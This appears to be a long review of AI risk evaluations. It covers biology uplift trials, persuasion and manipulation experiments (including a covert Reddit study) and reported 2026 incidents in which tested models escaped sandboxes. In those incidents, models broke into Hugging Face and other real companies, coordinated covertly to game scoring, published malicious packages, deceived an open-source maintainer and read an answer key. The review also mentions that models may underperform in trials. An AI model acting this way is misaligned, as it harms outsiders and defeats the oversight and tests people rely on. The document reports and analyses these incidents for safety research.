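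Participants with access to the models sent them an average of 23 messages a day, but both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and last weeks, people with a model came to think it helped them less, while those without one grew more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got details wrong on a harder task, and a beginner would have trouble noticing such errors. More training for participants might have helped them get better answers, although those who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

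### Beginners at a computer

A trial by Scale AI and SecureBio, published the same month, found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 people with little biology experience worked on eight sets of problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Their odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with a model as without one (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

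Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a fourfold increase in the odds is less than a fourfold increase in accuracy. The paper puts accuracy at about 5% without a model and just over 17% with one. From a 5% baseline, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with a model, and even 12% is more than double the baseline.

Participants with a model did better than those without one on seven of the eight sets. They scored 27.7% against 5.1% on the virology questions, and 41.3% against 10.4% on the pathogen questions. They also beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The one set where they did worse was a long virology exercise, on which they scored 53.4% against 58.2%. Everybody received the key scientific paper at the start of that exercise, which suggests that the models helped on the other sets partly by finding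 the right information. However, the researchers had also accidentally left out part of the exercise's instructions.

Only 47 of the participants were randomly assigned. The other ten, who came from fields such as philosophy and English, answered the short questions both with and without a model, switching on a fixed schedule. Comparing each person's results under the two conditions controls for differences between people, but results from ten people may not hold for beginners in general.

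The models often scored higher alone than participants did when using them. On the molecular biology questions, for example, the models got 49.2% right and participants using them got 25.3%. Participants' answers also had features of AI-written text. Somebody who copied a correct answer received full marks whether or not they understood it, so the trial was partly another test of the models.

Scale AI's *LLM novice uplift* lists the digital setting among its precautions, because a participant would still have to turn any knowledge into physical work. The digital setting made the trial safer, but it also means the fourfold figure does not measure whether participants could have done that work.

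### Trials published in 2026 with newer models

Anthropic has continued to test biologists with its newer models. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's test report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. None of them produced a complete protocol. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5.

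In a second trial, biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise planned a catastrophic attack. *CB Threat Models*, from the same summary, reports that graders found no plan that the model had greatly improved and that someone could credibly carry out.

Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, which is odd. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that a model may recognise an uplift trial and underperform in it, in which case the worse result would not mean that the model is less capable. Chance differences between the participants could also explain the result. The error counts alone don't favour either explanation.

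By June 2026 Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This was an overall judgment rather than the result of a single trial. The outside reviewers of the later Mythos 5.1 urged the company to expand its tests with human participants, and *Review of the CB risk determination* also called for independent risk assessments.

Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran the largest of these trials on a model that Amazon had not yet released. In the trial, 527 people with limited training wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, 139 of them in biology. Of those 139, 49 used the model from the start. The other 90 planned with the internet alone, and 45 of them then revised their plans with the model's help. This let the researchers test separately whether the model helped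 people write a plan and whether it helped them improve one.

A gain counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new plans and revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and a retest found no material uplift.

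In biology, the experts still rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases. The finding of no material uplift could also have missed a real effect. With groups of 49 and 90, the comparison of new plans had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and the correction for multiple comparisons lowered that chance. A real gain in only one of the two comparisons would not have counted. Requiring a gain in both makes a positive finding convincing, but it is less suited to showing that a model is safe, for the reason OpenAI gave in 2024.

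### Why the results seem to disagree

| What participants did | Number | Age of models | Effect of access to a model | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned an attack in teams | 12 teams of three | Summer 2023 | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale | 1.2 lower to 0.8 higher |
| Completed three laboratory tasks | 153 | Mid-2025 | 0.79 times the success rate | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Attempted a typical laboratory task (combined estimate) | 153 | Mid-2025 | 1.42 times the success rate | 0.74 to 2.62 |
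| Solved biology problems on a computer | 57 | Mid-2025 | 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer | 2.63 to 6.87 |

The sharpest contrast is between the laboratory trial and the computer trial. Both took place around the middle of 2025 and offered several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain the difference. The laboratory trial's models also weren't more restricted, since their safety filters were off.

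The type of work is a better explanation. A model can supply a complete written answer, but it can't keep bacteria out of a dish of cells, or notice that the cells look unhealthy unless someone shows it. Beginners in the laboratory needed several things besides correct instructions, and many were still held back because they lacked them. The sceptics Epoch AI described would have predicted this.

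The two results conflict less than the headlines "no significant difference" and "four times more accurate" suggest. Converted from odds to accuracy, the computer trial's range is roughly a 2.4-fold to 5.3-fold improvement, which just overlaps the range for a typical laboratory task. But an equal improvement in both trials wouldn't mean equal danger, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* advises against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends that researchers separately measure how well people find information, plan, troubleshoot, do physical work and recover from failure.

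Refusals and model quality help explain the difference between early and late planning trials. RAND's teams used 2023 models that often refused to answer, while Anthropic's participants used a stronger model without safeguards. The marking schemes and participants also differed, so the trials can't show how much of the difference came from better models.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum post about the Active Site trial, argues that help for experts matters more than help for beginners and will reach a dangerous level sooner. An expert can spot a wrong answer and already has the practical skills that beginners lacked. This is plausible, and a null result with beginners offers little reassurance about trained biologists, but a model also has less to teach someone who already knows the subject. The written trials with experts don't settle the question, and none of the trials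 described here compared experts with and without a model in a laboratory.

How much an improvement matters also depends on who receives it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that a state laboratory may gain little in relative terms because it is already capable, but that a small improvement there could have larger consequences than a big one for a person working alone. Someone with authorised access to a laboratory may need little help from a model.

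### The step that no trial includes

Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and did not require them to acquire materials. They also simplified some tasks and presented all of them separately, so participants didn't have to combine them into one project. The virus was harmless. A group that did well would have shown useful laboratory skills, but whether those skills were enough to make a weapon would still have been a matter of judgment.

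Planning trials cover more of the process, but they test only written plans. Experts must estimate whether a plan would work, and nobody can check their estimates by carrying out the plan. Gupta and colleagues call this limit irreducible. When an expert panel gives a plan a 5% or 10% chance of success, there is no record of similar attempts to show whether such panels are usually right.

Laboratory trials show what people can do with safe materials, while planning trials show only what they would try to do with dangerous ones. Running both on the same model, with similar participants, would at least show whether people who write better plans also do better in the laboratory.

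Researchers also haven't agreed on how large an improvement has to be before it is dangerous. For the same number of attempts, doubling the success rate from 10% to 20% adds far more successes than doubling it from one in a million to two in a million, and the total danger depends on how many people try. OpenAI raised this problem in 2024. Larger trials can't solve it, because they estimate the improvement but not the number of attackers.

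### Models that change before the trial ends

The Active Site trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results were published on 18 February 2026. The researchers gave participants access to GPT-5 only 15 days before the last session, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before it. Adding new models kept the trial realistic, but it meant that the trial tested a changing mixture of models. If the researchers had used only the original models, they would have known more exactly what they were measuring, but the results would have gone out of date sooner. The computer trial had the same problem, since Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through and only 11% of participants used it.

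Anthropic had already published its test report on Opus 4.6 by the time the laboratory results appeared. Mythos Preview followed in April and Mythos 5 in June. Running an eight-week laboratory trial on each model before release, and then analysing the samples, would have delayed all three. A two-day planning trial fits into a release schedule much more easily, and Amazon's case shows that a developer can use one to find a problem, change the model and test it again. The trials that developers can run in time are therefore mostly those without physical work.

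The delay matters less when a trial finds that a model clearly helps people, because a stronger successor with similar safeguards will probably help them at least as much. The finding therefore remains useful as a lower bound. A trial that finds no clear effect provides no such bound for the next model. Hong and colleagues warned against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them were likely to improve.

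## Persuasion experiments on simulated, consenting and unwitting people

Unlike participants in the biology trials, who used a model to get something done, participants in a persuasion test are the model's targets, so a faithful test has to change what somebody believes or does. A sandbox can stop a command from reaching an outside computer, but it can't protect a person who has already read the model's argument.

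Testers can also limit the harm by replacing the person with a second AI model, choosing a topic on which a changed opinion does little damage, asking for consent, and explaining afterwards what was false. Each of these measures makes the test less like the scam or propaganda campaign it is supposed to represent.

Not all persuasion is harmful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people evidence to weigh, while manipulation gets around their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting facts.

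### Simulated targets and archived arguments

The safest tests have no human target. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a game called MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist trying to get money from another model, GPT-4o, which starts with $100. Over 1,000 conversations, the version of o1 with safeguards received a payment 27% of the time, compared with 24% for the version without them. But it collected 4% of the available money, compared with 5% for the other version. Which version is the better con artist therefore depends on the measure, and both measures show only what works on GPT-4o.

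OpenAI also used old discussions from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI had its models write new replies to old posts, then asked human raters to score both these and the original human replies from 1 to 5. In 3,000 ratings, a model's reply scored higher than a randomly chosen human one about 80–90% of the time.

The original posters never saw these replies, so the test measured how persuasive an argument looks to a bystander. OpenAI rated o1's persuasion risk "Medium" because the model's writing was roughly as persuasive as people's but no better than that of the best human writers. In a separate comparison of political messages, the version with safeguards refused to write any, so only the version without safeguards has a score.

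Evidence on how well such substitutes predict effects on people is mixed. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models 3,016 pairs of replies from the same forum, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one that had not. The models saw each reply separately, played the original poster, and judged whether it would change their view. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

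Some models were persuaded too easily and others hardly at all, yet their responses matched each other considerably more than they matched the posters' responses. Adding more models as judges would therefore not correct the error. Replies that brought in new material worked better on people, while replies that stayed close to the original post worked better on the models. Another human might also struggle to guess what changed a stranger's mind, but a developer who used these models as stand-in targets would learn little about which arguments work on a particular person.

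Models do better at predicting averages, because individual quirks largely cancel out. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of simulated participants, describes work in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at about 0.85 to 0.94. A simulated audience might help a tester choose among short messages, but a long conversation depends on how one person reacts at each turn.

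*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied those reactions by asking people for their opinion after every message. About half hardly changed their minds. The others changed a lot early on and then partly returned to their original view. Ordinary AI models playing the target did not reproduce this pattern, and an AI judge gave them about 64 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people. A simulator that kept an explicit record of the target's related beliefs scored 81. Which persuader looked best also depended on the simulator, so a developer could get a different safety result just by changing the simulated target.

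A better simulator would make testing safer, because tests would need fewer human subjects. It would also give anyone who wanted to build a manipulative model an easier way to train it.

### Conversations with people who agreed to take part

The largest study with human participants is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), which *Science* published in December 2025. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the study compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

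Talking with GPT-4o changed people's opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message from it, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training were 3.5 points apart. Personalizing the argument, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average.

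Models persuaded best when they made many factual claims, but the same conditions tended to make those claims less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to make models more persuasive, since telling a model to make things up produced more false claims but did not significantly increase persuasion. Accuracy more likely fell because a model producing many claims quickly gets more of them wrong.

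A tester looking for the upper limit of persuasion had to mislead people more to find it. In the most persuasive conditions, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and about 30% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims per participant. The average condition produced about one false claim per participant. Across the whole study, automated fact-checking rated 19% of 466,769 claims as inaccurate, so participants read nearly 89,000 inaccurate claims, though the harm to any one person was probably small.

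The researchers also used transcripts from the first experiment to train more persuasive models for the later ones. This raised a small open model's persuasiveness from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. A record of which conversations changed people's minds is therefore an information hazard of the kind that biology testers worry about.

### Models against expert persuaders

A follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. These people had agreed to take part but did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The human persuaders included world debating champions and professional fundraisers, and were offered prizes of up to £1,000.

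| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, but it did not improve their results significantly. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, which suggests that its advantage came mostly from how much information it could supply. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and their suspicion that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

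The researchers measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Donations were about 21 pence higher after a conversation with AI than after a neutral chat, and about 7 pence higher after a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

Most of these effects faded. Between five and ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on donations either. The fading is only partly reassuring about the experiment's effect on participants, because the test moved some people's political views for most of a year. It is less reassuring about chatbots that people talk to every day, since nobody has yet shown whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

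Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts and withheld the rest. They said that transcripts often contain personal data, and that anyone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train persuasive models. They released the measurements needed to reproduce the reported results.

### Testing manipulation with invented products

Google DeepMind has continued to test its models on people since the studies Phuong described in 2024. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in nine studies covering public policy, investment and health. One group talked to a model that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. A second group talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was not told to use those tactics and was told not to deceive. The third group read one-sided information cards.

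The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they didn't, yet the two versions often changed people's minds about equally. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less success. A developer therefore couldn't judge a model's influence well just by counting manipulative phrases in its replies. Using simulated participants would have made that estimate worse, because the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people.

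Results in one setting also did little to predict results in another. The model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, where one version did worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons.

Akbulut and colleagues considered causing real harm indefensible, so they invented the investment funds, food supplements and campaign groups. Participants believed they were testing a new product or helping a real non-profit, and that their choices would cost them part of a small bonus. The researchers stopped them from leaving the browser window, since they could then have discovered that the organisations did not exist. Afterwards everyone watched a video explaining the deception, read a text and had to pass a quiz on it.

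Phishing is easier to test in one respect, because the researcher controls the link and can make it harmless. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent emails to 101 people who had agreed to take part. Of those who received a generic phishing email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 54% for personalised emails that AI had written without help. The groups were too small to show that AI and experts were equally good, and the models are now two years old, but people clicked much more often on either kind of email than on the generic one.

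### What consent does to the measurement

Consent changes who takes part and how they behave. People in these studies were paid to read, and the median conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes. Few people would otherwise give a stranger's political arguments that long, so the experiments may overstate what a campaign could do. Experiments with invented products may also overstate persuasion, because someone choosing between two supplements that don't exist can't weigh the model's advice against experience or the products' reputation.

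Other precautions probably make models look weaker. A real swindler can spend months gaining someone's trust, pick victims who are lonely or ill, and threaten them. No ethics board would allow an experiment that closely copied this. Debriefing also limits what researchers can learn about lasting effects, because a good explanation removes the false belief that a later survey would measure. Results from consenting participants can therefore overstate or understate a model's persuasiveness, and testers have no standard way to correct for this.

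Researchers can make an experiment more realistic than a debate about an invented fund without hiding it from participants. Moore and colleagues asked some participants to name a decision they actually faced, such as whether to leave a job, and had a model argue against the way they were leaning. These conversations changed participants' views significantly more than conversations on an unrelated topic did. The model argued for the other choice whether or not it was good for them. Consent makes such a test more acceptable, but following the model's advice is just as risky.

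*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) called for longer studies in real-world settings. By then, one team had already run a real-world study without the participants' consent.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on r/changemyview. The people they tried to persuade had not agreed to take part, and neither had the TaskRabbit worker in the GPT-4 tests or a software maintainer whom an agent tried to deceive in a later UK test. In their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers argued that earlier studies had relied on paid volunteers who knew they were being observed, so it was unclear whether the results held outside such artificial settings.

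Some replies were based only on the post. Others also used personal details, such as age and political leaning, that a model had guessed from the poster's history. A third group came from a model trained on replies that had done well on the forum. A researcher read every reply before it went up to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was published.

The replies nonetheless included invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the forum's rules banned automated accounts and undisclosed AI.

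The researchers analysed 478 posts, after dropping those that were later deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, replies to the post alone 17%, and replies from the forum-trained model 9%. Human replies earned one about 3% of the time. The draft also reports that no user voiced suspicion that the accounts were using AI.

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan. iAfrica reported that, according to a spokesperson, the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had advised informing participants as much as possible. This advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch reported in *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) that the researchers had not followed it. According to Sharwood, the forum's moderators said that the team had changed the design after approval without asking for another review.

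The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. The university at first replied that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. The Express Tribune reported that Ben Lee, Reddit's head of legal, condemned the experiment on moral and legal grounds. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action.

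The study's leader received a formal warning. The university told 404 Media that the committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. It also said that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. The draft circulated anyway, so its main figures are widely known, but outsiders lack the full paper and data needed to check them.

### Whether the secrecy was necessary

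The researchers argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. A hostile government or a swindler would not ask for consent, and people who know that some replies come from AI may read all of them more suspiciously. If the danger is that AI can influence a community without anyone noticing, warning people removes part of what the experiment was meant to measure.

The moderators replied that secrecy had been unnecessary, because OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of their forum and had not experimented on anyone without consent (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The comparison is a little unfair to the Zurich team, because OpenAI's raters judged arguments addressed to someone else, so its test could not show that a model had changed a poster's mind.

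Experiments with volunteers are a better alternative and have since answered most of the Zurich team's questions more reliably. The Zurich study compared AI replies with whatever people wrote, regardless of effort. The 2026 experiments randomly assigned participants to an AI or to a human with a strong incentive to win. They also concealed which partner was the AI, checked opinions months later and measured donations of real money. A delta is a public gesture on a forum that encourages people to award it, and may partly reflect politeness.

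The Zurich results can't show whether targeting posts with personal details had a large benefit or none at all. With about 160 posts in each condition, the observed gap was about one percentage point, with an uncertainty of roughly eight points either way. The 2025 study with volunteers, which used a different scale, estimated the benefit at 0.43 points, with a range from 0.22 to 0.64. Only the volunteer study was precise enough to show a benefit.

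The secret experiment provided some evidence that a study of volunteers could not. The posters had written about opinions they cared about, nobody was paying them to read the replies, and four months passed without a public complaint about AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because users may have suspected AI and kept quiet. People who post on r/changemyview have also asked strangers to change their minds, which makes them unusual targets. More than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis, so the success rates might have been different if all of them had stayed up.

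A forum could get much of the same evidence by asking users to opt in to receiving some AI replies over several months, without saying which ones. The study would exclude people who refused, and those who agreed might be more alert at first. These limitations seem small compared with the harm of the secret version, in which people discussed personal and political questions with AI posing as trauma survivors.

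### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

Shortly before the Zurich experiment became public, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers that its main safety policy tracks. OpenAI says the first version had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has three, none of them persuasion.

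thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, quotes the company's reasons. The policy covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that persuasion did not meet it. The company also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and pointed to its support for labelling standards and for state laws on the origin of AI-made content. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue, or handling it elsewhere in its policies.

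*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI considered only mundane, reversible harm, such as ordinary propaganda, and that much stronger models might persuade people in ways that are neither mundane nor reversible. On this view a company should keep measuring an ability because it can't predict how far the ability will grow.

Later evidence partly supports both sides. OpenAI had kept o1 at "Medium" partly because it did not outperform the best human writers. By 2026, a group of models that included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was beating champion debaters in conversation, so persuasive ability has passed the human benchmark OpenAI used for o1. But the measured effects were mostly temporary and concerned policy opinions and a £1 bonus, which are far from severe harm. Persuasion can also cause harm indirectly, such as by tricking an employee into handing over a password, and an average shift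 in political opinion is a poor measure of that.

The decision also affects who runs the tests. A company can remove an ability from its list without showing that its models lack it, and then has less reason to pay for trials with thousands of people. Google DeepMind still tests for harmful manipulation and included the results in its Gemini 3 Pro safety report. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the experiments with expert persuaders.

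## Reports of tests that harmed outsiders in 2026

The Zurich researchers deliberately experimented on people who had not agreed to take part. Between January and July 2026, several cyber testers did much the same by accident, when models that were supposed to attack invented targets went after real companies, software projects and individuals. The testers usually found out days or months later.

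### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws. It wanted to know what the models could do and what safeguards they would need before release, so it ran them with fewer protections than the versions its customers use. The models worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software through an internal download service that had a limited outside connection.

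According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models found previously unknown flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and copied private test material into a public dataset. They also got into someone else's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

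Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed in their messages. The most persistent agents (separate running copies of a model) were also the ones that OpenAI had given very large reasoning budgets.

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce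 a correct answer to any task, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers reached by the wrong route. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the route, so the attack did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and a day later the company traced the attack to its models. It could have known much sooner, because a team inside OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the download service. Security staff rebuilt it without understanding what the agents had been doing, and the cyber tests resumed.

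### Four cases in one contractor's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no others as serious.

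All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests built by Irregular. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left a connection open.

In one test, the invented target had nearly the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden text on the simulated target, came across the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It took credentials, reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account.

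Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry to get its simulated target to install it. The registry removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security firms that check new packages. One of the systems leaked a password or key, which the model used to enter that firm's database.

The other two cases began when a model lost its target. In one, the test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target machine on schedule. The model searched nearby addresses, broke into another company's system, and stopped after recognising that the company was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It then broke into an outsider's machine and read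 one person's private information.

When Anthropic wrote its first report, it had made contact with two of the three organisations it then knew about. Neither had noticed the intrusion.

Other developers had used the same test environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during an Irregular test, one of its models had exploited a real website that it mistook for the simulated target. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems.

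Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed. The three companies' announcements therefore don't describe three independent failures. Irregular traced the problem to a single scenario, the one with the unlucky company name, but Anthropic's other three cases arose in different scenarios.

In a milder case, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attacked nobody. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* reports that the model got out of a test environment developed by AISI and used by the security firm Frontier Security. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that the model went online, downloaded the answer key and read the solution.

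### An open connection at the UK institute

In late July, AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs in all. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it disabled the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in ten of the runs that went beyond what the institute had authorised. None involved an escape, because the models already had internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

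The most serious incident was an AI agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. Agents also sent malicious files to real people, and one left public notes offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task. Later agents found the notes and used the accounts that agent had left behind.

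On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Within about an hour they ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The activity had begun on 25 July. Staff detected it through the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. AISI found no lasting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

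| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | Meta | Moonshot (Kimi K3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Measure skill at exploiting software flaws | Measure hacking skill in capture-the-flag tasks | Compare two cyber ranges using seven models | Measure hacking skill in a capture-the-flag task | Measure hacking skill |
| Safeguards removed | Many of those in customers' versions | Filters and monitoring against misuse | Developers' filters against hacking | Some, according to a US senator's letter | Not reported |
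| Intended boundary | Sandbox without internet access | Simulated network without internet access | Simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools | Test environment without internet access | Sandbox without internet access |
| What failed | Models broke through the isolation | Setup mistake left a connection open | Nothing restricted what models did online | Setup mistake left a connection open | Model found a way online |
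| Who noticed, and when | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 20 July | Anthropic, in July and August, up to seven months afterwards | AISI, on 28 July, three days after the activity began | Not reported; public on 5 August | Frontier Security; public in early August |
| Harm | Servers, credentials and private data compromised | Four organisations' systems entered; malicious package ran on 15 systems | Real people targeted; no lasting harm found | One company's systems entered and changed | None reported |

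### Why the rates cannot be compared

Unauthorised actions occurred in 10 of AISI's 122 runs (8.2%). Anthropic's first count was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The two rates measure different things, so the roughly 1,900-fold difference between them is not a direct comparison of how often the tests went wrong.

Every AISI run had a working internet connection that the model was supposed to use. Anthropic counted runs in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did. Most of those models may never have discovered that they could. The tests also differed in difficulty, and some of AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

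The two organisations also counted different events. Anthropic looked for break-ins to real systems, while AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope, such as registering an account with an outside service. Most of the actions AISI found were unsuccessful, and its total would have been much lower under Anthropic's definition.

The overall rate also depends on which models were tested. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 AISI runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models had no such incidents in 44 runs, which is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. The 21% figure is itself uncertain because some agents picked up notes and accounts that earlier agents had left, so the incidents were not independent. This problem is far worse in OpenAI's case, where 700 agents joined a single attack.

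Dividing Anthropic's seven affected runs by the 481 million transcripts it searched gives a rate of about one in 69 million, but that figure mostly reflects how many of those transcripts were irrelevant.

Nobody knows how many cases remain unreported. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the security firm Xbow revealed its own older incident only after OpenAI came forward. About seven months earlier, Xbow had forgotten to turn on its safeguards in a lab test, and its agent had stolen credentials and used them to explore the target's internal messaging system. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions.

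After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the disclosures did not establish an industry-wide pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Case reports can prove that a kind of harm is possible and, if the records are good, show how it happened, but they cannot show how often it happens. Estimating that would require running the same models under fixed conditions and counting every failure.

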